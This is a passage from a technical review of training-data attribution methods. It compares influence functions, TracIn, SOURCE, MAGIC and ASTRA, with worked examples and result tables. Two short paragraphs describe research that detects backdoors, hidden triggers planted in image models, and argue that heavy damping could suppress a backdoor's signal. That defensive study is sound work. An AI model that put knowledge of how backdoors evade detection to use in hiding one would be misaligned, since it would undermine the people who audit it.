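| One push, TracIn | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| A push at all eleven steps, true shift | −0.20 | −17.1 |
| A push at all eleven steps, TracIn | −1.1 | −1.1 |
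| Classical influence formula | −0.20 | +0.20 |

With positive curvature and a constant push, the true shift settles at exactly the value that the classical formula gives. The formula uses the inverse Hessian to compute this final value directly, so it fails when the curvature is negative and the shift never settles. TracIn then underestimates the shift by a factor of about 15, and the classical formula gets even the direction wrong.

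Schioppa and colleagues tested how much the missing term matters in a real network by retraining BERT, a pretrained language model, on a slightly altered loss. They compared the parameter change predicted by TracIn with that predicted by the full recursion. TracIn added error at every size of alteration they tried except the smallest, an extra weight of 0.0001.

The criticism is fair if TracIn is meant to predict the effect of retraining. But Garima and colleagues define an idealised score that divides the total fall in a test example's loss over one actual training run among the training examples, so that their scores add up to exactly that fall. On a digit network, the gradient products had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual step-by-step changes in loss. This supports TracIn as an account of the loss changes during a run, but it is not evidence of what would have happened without a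 particular training example.

The missing term was already known. *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) had defined influence as the difference between a training run and the same run with one example absent at every step. Both runs start from the same parameters, so the definition doesn't depend on reaching a minimum. Garima and colleagues thought the Hessian used in this approach might help the idealised version of TracIn, but they set it aside because that version requires the debugger to know the test example before training begins. Later estimators that follow the full run use the Hessian again.

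### When a small change stops being small

The fifth assumption is that final parameters change in proportion to ε. Schioppa and colleagues test it through parameter divergence, the distance between the parameters of two training runs that differ only by a small change in the loss. Let S be the sum of the learning rates over all the steps so far. Let C limit how much the altered loss changes the gradient per unit of ε, and let A limit how sharply the loss can curve. Theorem 3 then gives

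distance after T steps ≤ C ε S (1 + exp(2AS))

One would expect the factor S from adding up small changes, as TracIn does. The exponential comes from feedback. Two runs at different points compute different gradients, which can move the runs further apart, and their gradients then differ more.

An upper bound can't show that runs diverge, only that the argument doesn't rule it out. This bound is also very loose. In the example with curvature −5 and eleven pushes, the true shift is 17.1 per unit of ε, but the bound is about 66,000. With curvature +5, the bound is the same and the true shift is 0.2.

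Two training runs can diverge while the linear prediction stays accurate. In the one-parameter example, the curvature is constant, so the final shift is exactly proportional to ε however large it grows. For any fixed number of steps, the bound is also proportional to ε, so a small enough change in weight keeps the two runs close. In a network, however, gradients and curvatures vary across parameter space. Once the two runs have moved apart, they train on differently shaped parts of the loss, and a slope measured at ε = 0 no longer describes the distance between them. Someone debugging a model can't avoid this by choosing a smaller ε, because deleting an example fixes ε at −1/n.

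The argument depends on experiments. Schioppa and colleagues used BERT fine-tuned on SST-2, a task of classifying sentences as positive or negative, and a ResNet trained from scratch on the CIFAR-10 photos. They trained each model twice from an intermediate checkpoint, once normally and once with extra weight on 16 training examples. Both runs used the same batches in the same order and the same random choices for dropout, so differences between them were not due to chance.

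The distance between the runs still grew almost exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly. In BERT's slower phase, a straight line fitted the logarithm of the distance with an R² of at least 0.9. Its slope was between 30 and 130 per unit of S, depending on how much extra weight the 16 examples had. If BERT's learning rate stayed at the 0.00001 of its original fine-tuning, the distance doubled about every 500 to 2,300 steps.

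### Influence fades

Schioppa and colleagues also tested the scores, because divergence in the parameters would matter little if the scores still ranked examples correctly. They picked 32 training examples and 16 test examples and computed influence scores for all 512 pairs at one checkpoint. From there, they continued training once normally and then once for each of the 32 training examples, with that example's weight reduced by 1/100. At every step, they correlated the scores with the actual differences in test loss. They repeated this 9 times for the ResNet and 25 times for BERT, with new examples each time.

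For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and hovered around zero. The pattern was the same when starting from a later checkpoint, and for T5, another pretrained language model. TracIn did no better with three checkpoints than with one. The correlation for BERT lasted longer when the further training used plain gradient descent instead of Adam, the optimiser that had trained BERT.

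For the ResNet, however, influence scores were not accurate even as predictions over a few training steps. TracIn's correlation peaked at about 0.3 and then declined, though more slowly than it did for BERT. A vision transformer, a different kind of image network, reached a high peak on the same photos, also with plain gradient descent, so Schioppa and colleagues suspect that the ResNet's architecture caused its low peak.

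In these tests, the scores had no predictive power at any step when Schioppa and colleagues used the conjugate gradient method, the usual solver for inverse-Hessian-vector products. That method assumes that all curvatures are positive. The early correlation appeared when they switched to the conjugate residual method, which doesn't make this assumption. Some reports that influence functions predict nothing may therefore be due to the choice of solver.

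Schioppa and colleagues conclude that an influence score can at most predict the effect of a limited number of further training steps, and that it should not be judged by retraining from scratch. The fading correlation supports this as a practical rule, but their explanation for the fading is less certain. They computed the scores at the starting checkpoint and kept them fixed, while the recursion shows that the true first-order effect changes at every step. The correlation could therefore fade because the fourth assumption fails, well before the fifth does. In that case, an estimator that tracked these changes during training might predict further ahead, and the short range of the predictions would be partly a limitation of methods that use little compute.

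The size of the perturbation also matters. A reduction of 1/100 at every step is 500 times stronger than deleting one of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Real deletions should therefore stay predictable for longer, but not indefinitely, because under exponential growth a change 500 times smaller needs only about nine doublings to reach the larger change's initial size.

### The question that the scores answer

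Bae and colleagues looked for the quantity that influence functions, as computed in practice, estimate well. They started with leave-one-out retraining from random initial parameters and changed it step by step until it matched the influence estimate. Three of the resulting differences are gaps, which come from changing the quantity being estimated, and two are errors, which come from approximating the final quantity.

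The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the original random parameters and continuing training from the final ones. The proximity gap comes from damping, which penalises changes to the parameters. The non-convergence gap comes from stopping training early, so that continuing without an example mostly shows the effect of the extra training.

The earlier example with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 illustrates the non-convergence gap. Suppose training stopped at θ = 5 instead of at the mean, 4. If we then remove the 1 and train to convergence, θ stays at 5, the mean of 2, 3 and 10, so the 1 seems to have had no effect. But further training on all four numbers would have lowered θ to 4. Removing the 1 therefore raised the end point by 1, which offset the drop of 1 from the extra training. The influence formula, applied at θ = 5, predicts a change of (5 − 1)/4 = +1. Bae and colleagues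 call the effect of the extra training a nuisance and argue that influence functions are more useful than retraining in this respect.

Their replacement for retraining is the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It starts from the current parameters θₛ, whether or not training has converged, and finds the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θₛ, xᵢ)) − εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²

where f(θ, x) is the model's output on input x, and ε is now the weight taken away from z, so full removal means ε = 1/n. The second term rewards the model for getting worse on z. The third is the damping penalty.

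The first term replaces the training loss. D is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss at the new output lies above a straight-line extrapolation from the old output. For the squared loss ½(y − label)², it equals half the squared difference between the new and old outputs, and the label drops out. The model then trains towards its own current predictions instead of the true labels. This makes θₛ optimal when ε = 0, so the parameters don't move unless z's weight changes. The PBRF describes how the model would change if it had to get worse on one example while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to what they are.

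In the example stopped at θ = 5, with no damping, the PBRF for removing the 1 gives θ = 6.33, a change of +1.33. The influence estimate of +1 is 0.33 too small because removing a quarter of the data is a large change. Bae and colleagues call this the linearisation error. The solver error is the additional error from approximating the inverse-Hessian-vector product.

Bae and colleagues measured all five by removing 20 random training examples one at a time and comparing the resulting models' outputs on the training data. The table shows the average distance each source contributed. The rows can't be compared with one another because the models have different kinds of output.

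| Model and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearisation error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two medical datasets | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two-hidden-layer network, clothing images | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, digits | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| ResNet-20, digits | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
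| Small transformer, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

In the image networks, the three gaps account for nearly all the disagreement with retraining. The result is less clear for the transformer, the only language model in the set, because its two errors total about 8, more than a quarter of its proximity gap.

The near-zero errors are weaker evidence than they look. Removing one example from thousands while holding the model in place barely moves it, so the PBRF and the influence estimate both stay very close to the starting model. They would be close to each other even if the estimate ranked the examples badly. The better evidence is how well the influence estimates agree with each reference about the change in test loss. Bae and colleagues found these rank correlations for networks trained on a tenth of the digits:

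| Network | Retraining from the start | Continuing from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 removed examples, chance alone produces correlations beyond ±0.45 about one time in twenty, so the middle column is mostly noise and LeNet's 0.52 is not impressive. The correlations in the PBRF column are still far higher than those in the other two. The scores therefore contain information about the model, but almost none about what would happen after retraining from scratch.

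Part of this success comes from the way Bae and colleagues built the reference. They gave the PBRF the same simplifications that influence functions make, and replacing its curves with local approximations yields exactly the damped influence formula with a standard approximation to the Hessian. Agreement therefore shows that the calculation is sound, but not that the PBRF is worth estimating. The PBRF also depends on an arbitrary damping value, λ, so two people who choose different values are estimating different PBRFs.

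Influence estimates also agreed surprisingly well with a less artificial reference. Bae and colleagues continued training twice from the finished model, once with all the data and once without the example, and took the difference between the results. This cancels much of the effect of extra training, and readers can understand it without knowing what a Bregman divergence is. On four datasets, the difference had a rank correlation with the influence estimates of between 0.52 and 0.75, compared with −0.14 to 0.57 for a single continued run and 0.71 to 0.88 for the PBRF. Some of the recorded failures of influence functions, including those in tests that continued training from an unconverged model, may therefore come from leaving out the second run.

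### Near in time or near in behaviour

Schioppa and colleagues treat influence as a prediction that is local in time. The model trains normally on slightly altered data, and the prediction holds for a limited number of steps. Bae and colleagues set no time limit but keep the model's outputs and parameters close to their original values.

Training briefly and penalising distance from the starting point often have nearly the same effect, because a model that trains briefly doesn't move far. Bae and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the two have similar effects for simple bowl-shaped losses. Suppose a parameter gets a constant push of size 1, with a learning rate of 0.1. In a nearly flat direction with curvature 0.01, it would eventually move by 100, but after 100 steps it has moved only 9.5. With a distance penalty (damping) of 0.1, it would move 9.1 in the same direction. In a steep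 direction with curvature 5, both methods allow almost the full movement of 0.2.

Where the curvature is negative, ordinary training and the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) respond differently to reweighting an example. Ordinary training amplifies the resulting change in the parameters, so the short-term prediction soon becomes inaccurate. The PBRF's penalties oppose that drift, which is why Bae and colleagues report tiny linearisation errors while Schioppa and colleagues report exponential divergence. Schioppa and colleagues think the two analyses agree in the convex case and that theirs is more general. They are right when the goal is to predict real training, which has no penalty for changing old predictions.

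The fading may also depend on how close the model is to a minimum. Bae and colleagues trained their small networks for 1,000 passes through the data, and their standard procedure continued training for another 500. If the paired runs followed that procedure, the scores still agreed moderately with the results after the extra 500 passes, while BERT's scores stopped being useful after far less training. In the one-parameter recursion, shifts near a true minimum settle down instead of growing, which may explain the difference. But the experiments also differ in network size, task and perturbation strength, and neither paper isolates the cause.

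### Does a debugger want a local answer?

In the earlier example of the bird mistaken for a deer, a high influence score, read locally, supports only the prediction that the network would favour "deer" slightly less if the suspect training photo had slightly less weight and the network otherwise stayed much the same. The score doesn't establish that the network would have recognised the bird without the photo, or even that a small correction would change the answer.

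A local prediction suits a developer who plans only a few corrective steps, and Schioppa and colleagues use influence in this local sense to choose examples for fine-tuning. But their theory doesn't give the number of steps for which a score stays valid. That number was small for BERT, and the ResNet's scores were poor from the beginning. For another model, a developer can find it only by running the paired training that the scores were supposed to replace.

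A local answer is also more useful for understanding one particular model. Bae and colleagues' version is about the network that made the mistake, whereas retraining from scratch produces a different network.

But a finished model's sensitivity to a training example can differ from the effect that example had during training. A photo may have caused a fault early in training yet have little influence now, because the network already fits it well. Garima and colleagues observe that checkpoints saved after training has converged add little to their scores, since the gradients there are tiny. A score computed only at the end can miss the cause of a fault, so finding that cause requires a method that examines the course of training.

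Defending influence scores as local predictions gives no reason to use them when the plan is to delete examples and retrain from scratch. Bae and colleagues also found that the linearisation error rose sharply as they removed more of the data, so even the local predictions are less accurate when many examples are deleted at once.

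## The case for better estimators

Some researchers still want influence functions to predict the results of retraining. They think differentiating a model's behaviour with respect to an example's weight is sound, and they blame the poor results on crude approximations to that derivative.

Proponents of better estimators want to replace two shortcuts in the classical influence formula. The formula uses only the finished model and ignores the training run that produced it, and it depends on an inverse Hessian that most solvers approximate badly. Work on these two problems has raised the agreement between influence estimates and actual retraining, in one case to almost 1, but that result requires unusually well-behaved training and as much computation per test example as several training runs.

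### The product behind the scores

The recursion in the previous section already contains the exact derivative. Rearranged, it reads Dₜ₊₁ = (I − ηₜHₜ)Dₜ − ηₜgₜ, where I is the identity matrix. Each training step multiplies the existing shift in the parameters by I − ηₜHₜ and then adds a new push from the example. If Jₜ stands for I − ηₜHₜ, the shift after m steps is

Dₘ = −(Jₘ₋₁ ⋯ J₁ η₀g₀ + Jₘ₋₁ ⋯ J₂ η₁g₁ + … + ηₘ₋₁gₘ₋₁)

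Computing this sum is called unrolled differentiation. Each push is multiplied by the J of every later step. In a direction with curvature σ, J scales the push by 1 − ησ, which is why the push faded under positive curvature and grew under negative curvature in the earlier example. In a flat direction, J is close to 1, so the push persists to the end of training.

TracIn replaces every J with the identity matrix I. The classical formula uses the final model's Hessian and gradient at every step and assumes that training runs forever. The sum is then a geometric series, which converges to −H⁻¹g if all the curvatures are positive and the learning rate is small enough. Newer methods keep more of the product of the J matrices.

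### SOURCE: averages over stretches of training

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) introduces SOURCE, which divides the training run into a few segments and treats the Hessian, the gradients and the learning rate as constant on average within each one. SOURCE estimates these averages from saved checkpoints. Bae, Lin and colleagues used six checkpoints in three segments, covering the early, middle and late parts of training.

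For a segment of K steps with learning rate η, SOURCE needs two numbers for each direction with curvature σ:

- (1 − exp(−ηKσ))/σ, which multiplies the example's average gradient to give the shift that builds up during the segment
- exp(−ηKσ), the share of any earlier shift that survives the segment

With a learning rate of 0.1, about 90% of an earlier shift remains after 100 steps in a direction with curvature 0.01, and almost none remains in a direction with curvature 5. SOURCE can therefore estimate how data from an early stage of training affects a model later trained on other data, which the classical formula cannot represent.

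SOURCE also provides a way to interpret damping. The first expression is close to 1/(σ + λ) with λ = 1/(ηK), so an influence function with that damping is roughly SOURCE with a single segment. This is why brief training and a distance penalty had nearly the same effect in the earlier example.

These simplifications limit what SOURCE can predict. It uses an approximate Hessian with no negative curvatures, partly because negative ones would make the exponentials unstable. Every earlier shift therefore either persists or shrinks, so SOURCE cannot reproduce the exponential growth that Schioppa and colleagues measured. It also predicts an average over possible batch orders rather than the effect in one particular run.

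Bae, Lin and colleagues tested SOURCE on regression, image, text-classification and language-modelling tasks, using models of up to 120 million parameters. With attribution scores from a single training run, SOURCE had a higher linear datamodeling score than TracIn, TRAK and influence functions on every task. With attribution scores averaged over ten runs, it scored highest on every task except CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-9, a small convolutional network.

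SOURCE's advantage was clearest where the classical assumptions fail most obviously. In one test, 30% of the training images had random labels and training stopped after three passes through the data. Influence functions did worse than TracIn, and SOURCE did best. In another test, the model was trained on one dataset and then on a second, and the task was to estimate how the first had affected the final model. SOURCE with one training run typically beat the other methods with ten.

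They also ran a test closer to debugging. For each of 100 correctly classified test examples, they removed the training examples each method scored highest, retrained, and checked whether the prediction flipped. Removing the examples SOURCE chose flipped more predictions than removing those chosen by the other methods.

However, the influence functions in these comparisons used damping of only 0.00000001, while SOURCE has damping built in through the length of training. Some of SOURCE's lead may come from better damping, which a user could add to the classical formula without extra computation.

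### MAGIC: the whole run

When SOURCE came out, its developers knew of no exact unrolled derivative for a model with more than 300,000 parameters. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) computed exact derivatives for GPT-2, with 125 million parameters, and Gemma-2B, with about two billion. They fine-tuned Gemma with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

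MAGIC works backwards through training:

1. Compute the gradient of the test loss at the final parameters.
2. Load the parameters, optimiser state and batch from the previous step, and record how the test loss depends on the weight of each example in that batch.
3. Carry the gradient back through that step, and repeat until the start of training.
4. For each training example, add up the contributions from all the steps.

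One backward pass gives the influence of every training example on one test example. Saving every intermediate state would take too much memory, so MAGIC saves a few and recomputes the rest. The number it saves grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. In practice, a pass takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

Ilyas and Engstrom also changed what the scores should predict. Data attribution can't explain differences that come from the random seed, so they fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, and predict how this particular model would have turned out if some examples had been left out of training. They call this single-model attribution.

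The predictions were tested by removing random subsets of the training data, retraining with the same randomness, and comparing the predicted test losses with the actual ones. With 1% of the data removed, the linear datamodeling score was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B the score was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The score for GPT-2 was also close to 1. The linear datamodeling score is a rank correlation, so it doesn't check the size of the predicted losses, but that was about right too.

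The comparison with existing methods is not quite fair, because TRAK and ordinary influence functions are designed to predict the average outcome over many seeds, so effects specific to one run lower their scores on a fixed-seed test. The 0.96 also cannot be compared directly with the scores in SOURCE's main tests, where half the data was missing and the reference was an average over seeds. MAGIC's accuracy declined as Ilyas and Engstrom increased the share of data removed, up to a maximum of 20%.

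They correctly point out that averaging perfect single-model predictions over many seeds would also predict the average outcome, but this would multiply the compute by the number of seeds, and their experiments all keep the seed fixed. For debugging, predicting the outcome for a fixed seed is often enough, since the fault belongs to one model and the developer can reuse its seed. If the developer retrains with a new seed or data order, the near-perfect scores no longer apply.

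MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning a small change in the data weights causes only a small change in the derivative. Doubling the weight added to an example should then roughly double the change in test loss. Ilyas and Engstrom say that many standard training routines fail this condition and that finding a smooth variant can take work. For Gemma, they added a constant inside a square root in the Adam optimiser to keep the derivatives from becoming too large.

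The MAGIC paper's simple workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then can't attribute anything to the data in those first steps. The paper's CIFAR-10 run had only 600 steps (12 passes of 50 batches), so the workaround would leave out much of the training.

### Does influence have to fade?

MAGIC's ResNet-9 result covers a full training run from random parameters, so influence doesn't always fade after a few steps. But the result doesn't refute Schioppa and colleagues' measurements, because the two experiments differ in several ways.

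MAGIC differentiates through every later training step, which avoids the outdated scores that may explain part of the fading. Schioppa and colleagues also used ordinary training set-ups, without searching for smooth ones. Their findings are consistent with Ilyas and Engstrom's argument that when training isn't smooth, no method that adds up scores for individual examples can predict the outcome well.

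The size of the change matters too. Removing 1% of the CIFAR-10 images reduces the total weight by 1/100, the same amount as in Schioppa and colleagues' test. But MAGIC's test spread the reduction over 500 random images, whose gradients partly cancel, while Schioppa and colleagues applied all of it to one example.

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing fading directly. They studied methods that follow the training run and separated the sources of error, but they did not test MAGIC.

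One large error came from using a formula derived for the wrong optimiser. Most modern networks are trained with AdamW, which adjusts each parameter's step using running averages of past gradients and their squares. Removing an example changes those averages, and formulas derived for plain gradient descent don't account for this. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and compared the estimates from both formulas with the actual effect of leaving an example out of one training step and repeating the rest of the run. The table gives the rank correlations.

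| Model and data | Highest learning rate | Plain formula | AdamW formula | Lowest learning rate | Plain formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, digits | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
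| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The AdamW formula did better in every row, but its scores weren't always usable. The largest relative gain, 500%, raised the convolutional network's score from 0.015 to only 0.090.

The learning rate mattered at least as much for the digit networks. Most of the remaining error came from treating the parameter change as linear, and it grew with both the learning rate and the number of training steps left. The AdamW formula ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at every learning rate when they were used near the end of training, but it was less accurate for earlier examples, especially at high rates. In ordinary training, then, even a formula that follows the run loses accuracy as training continues, but it does so more slowly at a lower learning rate.

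The learning rate can't be the whole explanation. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned GPT-2 with a peak rate of 0.0008, eight times the highest that Deng and colleagues used for that model, and still scored close to 1. This may be because they used a smoothed optimiser, or because they tested the removal of whole subsets from the entire run, while Deng and colleagues removed single examples from single steps.

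Deng and colleagues also derived an estimate of each score's error that needs no retraining, only one extra Hessian-vector product per training step. On two small digit networks, the estimate's rank correlation with the true size of the error in the predicted parameter change was between 0.83 and 0.89. If this holds for larger models, a developer could see which scores to distrust without the paired training that Schioppa and colleagues' approach requires. However, the estimate covers error across all the parameters, and some of that error may not affect the prediction under investigation.

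### Better inverses

Researchers who keep the classical formula have tried to compute its inverse-Hessian-vector product more accurately. Many replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which treats the network's output as linear in its parameters near their current values. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues with the usual losses, so any positive damping makes it invertible.

LiSSA, the solver that Koh and Liang used, relies on a geometric series. For a number a between 0 and 2, 1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …, and a similar series gives the inverse of a suitably scaled matrix. LiSSA applies the series to the gradient of the test loss, estimating the Hessian from a new random batch at each iteration. With enough iterations it approaches the right answer, but it must be rerun for each test example.

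LiSSA converges slowest in directions where the loss is flat. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that stopping it after J iterations with step size α has about the same effect as adding 1/(αJ) to the damping λ. With a step size of 0.01 and 1,000 iterations, setting λ to 0.001 gives effective damping of about 0.1. This matches SOURCE's formula because LiSSA is a form of gradient descent on a fixed approximation of the loss. In some published comparisons, LiSSA did worse than leaving the Hessian out.

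K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) avoids the iterations by assuming a simple structure for the Hessian. It treats each layer separately. Within a layer, the gradient for one example is the product of two vectors, the layer's inputs and the gradient with respect to its outputs. K-FAC assumes that these vary independently, so it can replace the layer's part of the Hessian with two much smaller matrices. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries, while K-FAC's two matrices have a million each.

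EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues used for their 52-billion-parameter model, keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but remeasures the curvature along each one. This takes another million numbers for the same layer. A developer computes the directions and curvatures once per model and reuses them for every test example. But extra computation cannot correct EK-FAC's assumptions. These are stronger for convolutional layers, where EK-FAC also ignores correlations between positions in the image.

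Wang and colleagues combine the two approaches in ASTRA, which uses EK-FAC to rescale the steps of a LiSSA-style solver. This speeds up convergence in flat directions. The first iteration gives the EK-FAC answer, and later ones correct it. The solver usually settled within 200 iterations, and one step size worked in all the cases they plotted, whereas the best step size for the ordinary solver varied by a factor of 100.

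With half the data removed and the results averaged over seeds, ASTRA's linear datamodeling score was around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging the scores of several models often raised it to 0.6. For the ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the averaged score was 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. Since both methods used the same damping, the gain must come from the better inverse.

That is good evidence that poor solvers caused some of the recorded failures. Wang and colleagues also call accurately computed influence functions strongly predictive, which seems generous for a rank correlation of 0.5. Poor solvers can't explain every failure, though. Basu and colleagues found low correlations in some small networks with an exact Hessian, and Hong and colleagues found that depth hurt even the exact version.

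### Sampling instead of inverting

Bayesian influence functions avoid the inverse Hessian entirely. They make many small random changes to the trained parameters and check whether the losses on the training example and the test example rise and fall together. The score is minus the covariance of the two losses.

The usual sampler changes the parameters by taking ordinary gradient steps with added noise. The gradient steps keep it in regions where the training loss is low, and a penalty holds it near the trained parameters. The sampler can move much farther along flat directions than steep ones, so the covariance gives flat directions more weight, as the inverse Hessian does. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, note that for small movements the covariance approximately equals a damped influence function, with the penalty acting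 as damping.

In the four-number example, suppose the sampler moves θ around 4 with a variance of 0.1. The gradients are −6 for the training value 10 and 2 for the test value 2. Their product times the variance is −1.2, close to the exact covariance of −1.195. The score is therefore 1.195, about a tenth of the classical influence of 12, and a constant factor like this doesn't affect the ranking.

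*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that the method matches the best classical influence functions and scales to models with billions of parameters. The method has the greatest advantage when someone has only a few questions about a large model, because it doesn't require a compute-intensive Hessian approximation first. However, users still have to choose the sampler's settings, including the strength of the penalty, which is a choice similar to setting the damping in classical methods.

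Lyons Keenan and colleagues used the same covariances to detect backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. They checked whether a suspicious input's loss moved together with the losses on trusted examples. On image models, their detector averaged 0.93 on a standard rating of backdoor defences, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. This suggests the covariances capture something real about how a model handles an input, but they didn't test whether the covariances predict the effects of retraining.

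### How damping changes the ranking

The amount of damping can change which training example ranks first. Suppose a model has one direction with curvature 1 and another with curvature 0.001, and the test example's gradient is 1 in both. Photo A has a gradient of 1 in the steep direction only, and photo B has a gradient of 0.05 in the flat direction only. With damping of 0.01, the scores have magnitudes of 0.99 for A and 4.5 for B, so B ranks first. With damping of 0.1, the magnitudes are 0.91 and 0.50, so A ranks first.

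SOURCE's rule, λ = 1/(ηK), would settle this by setting the damping λ from the learning rate η and the number of training steps K. At a learning rate of 0.1, it gives damping of 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.001 after 10,000. Photo A matters more in the shorter run, because training has barely moved the parameters in the flat direction, and photo B matters more in the longer run. For Adam-type optimisers, the rule gives each parameter its own damping.

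This is a better way to choose the damping value than picking one that keeps the solver stable, but practice varies. TRAK uses no damping, and Wang and colleagues adopted the values that SOURCE implies.

Influence estimates for real networks are also sensitive to how a method treats flat directions. K and Søgaard had already found that small changes in damping altered the scores a lot. Wang and colleagues restricted the inverse to directions above a minimum curvature, using networks trained on images of digits and clothing, and the linear datamodeling score fell considerably when they kept only the steeper directions. At least when the aim is to predict retraining, this counts against heavy damping and against Arnoldi-based influence, which keeps a few dozen of the steepest directions.

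Flat directions may matter even more for planted faults. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to rely mainly on directions that barely affect normal behaviour, because otherwise it would lower the model's ordinary accuracy. They checked this in a toy model. If it also holds in large networks, heavy damping would suppress much of the signal a debugger is looking for.

### What the methods cost

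The accuracy figures below come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. "Half removed" means the reference models were trained on random halves of the data, with results averaged over seeds.

| Method | What it must store | Cost per test example | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSSA | Final model | Up to thousands of solver iterations, then a gradient for each training example | Improves more slowly than ASTRA; very sensitive to step size |
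| EK-FAC influence | Final model and its factored Hessian | One multiplication by the stored inverse, then a gradient for each training example | 0.25 on ResNet-9, several models averaged, half removed |
| ASTRA | Same as EK-FAC | EK-FAC's cost plus a few hundred iterations | About 0.5 in many settings; 0.6 on ResNet-9, several models averaged, half removed |
| SOURCE | Six checkpoints and a factored Hessian for each segment | About six times EK-FAC's overall cost, or three times in a faster version | Above EK-FAC influence on nearly every task |
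| AdamW formula | Record of the training run | One backward pass through the run scores all training examples | 0.09 to 0.84, one example removed from one step |
| MAGIC | A few saved states at a time, and everything needed to replay the run | Three to five times the cost of training | 0.96 and 0.97, 1% removed, fixed seed |
| Bayesian influence | Final model and the sampled losses | Losses on the test and training examples at every sampled setting | Reported to match the best classical methods |

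The best choice depends partly on how many predictions the developer wants to investigate. For one CIFAR-10 image, MAGIC took about 15 minutes on a single graphics processor, and Ilyas and Engstrom found TRAK and EK-FAC 20 to 100 times slower. But most of the computation in those two methods is shared between test examples, while MAGIC must be rerun for each one. MAGIC would lose its speed advantage somewhere between 20 and 100 bad predictions, and would take more than ten days to investigate a thousand.

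The choice of estimator also depends on what the developer has kept. MAGIC needs the exact data order, seed and optimiser settings, and SOURCE needs checkpoints from during training. A developer with just the final weights and the training data can use only EK-FAC, ASTRA, LiSSA or sampling.

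## What an influence score should be tested against

For one small network, Bae and colleagues found that influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the proximal Bregman response function and 0.01 with retraining from scratch. Whether the method works on that network depends on which comparison should count, and the three positions disagree about that. According to *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026), a major lesson of recent work is to separate the target of an attribution from the approximation used to estimate it.

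### Three choices behind every score

In the framework of Li and colleagues, someone who asks about influence has to choose a behaviour measure, an intervention and a counterfactual training process. The intervention is the change to the training data, such as deleting an example or giving it more weight. The counterfactual training process is whatever turns that change into a new model, for instance retraining from scratch or taking one more gradient step. Once all three are fixed, the influence of a training example z on a test example t has a definite value,

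I(t, z) = E[B(t, θ′) − B(t, θ₀)]

where B is the behaviour measure, θ₀ the original model and θ′ the changed one. E is an average over any randomness in training.

An estimate can miss this value, and that is approximation error. But two methods that make different choices aim at different values, which Li and colleagues call specification mismatch. It is common, because the standard methods differ in exactly these choices:

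| Method | Behaviour measure | Intervention | Training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Loss on the test example | More weight on one example | One gradient step |
| TracIn and similar | Loss on the test example | More weight on one example | Sum over the training run |
| Influence functions | Loss on the test example | Very slightly more weight | Re-optimising near the current model |
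| Leave-one-out retraining | Any | Removal | Retraining |

To see how much each choice matters, they trained a regularised logistic regression on 20,000 images from FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale photos of clothing in ten classes. Its training loss has a single minimum, so they could compute the quantities almost exactly and rule out solver error. They ranked 1,000 training images by their influence on each of 1,000 test images, changing one choice at a time.

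The table reports Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair. It is 1 if the rankings order every pair the same way, 0 if they agree on half the pairs, and −1 if one reverses the other. The last column gives the overlap between the top 5% of each ranking.

| Choice that changed | Comparison | Kendall's τ | Shared top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour measure | Loss and smooth margin | 1.000 | 100% |
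| Behaviour measure | Loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 93% |
| Behaviour measure | Loss and logit | 0.408 | 79% |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.00001 | 0.980 | 94% |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 | 59% |
| Training process | One gradient step and five | 0.957 | 91% |
| Training process | One gradient step and inverse Hessian | 0.043 | 38% |

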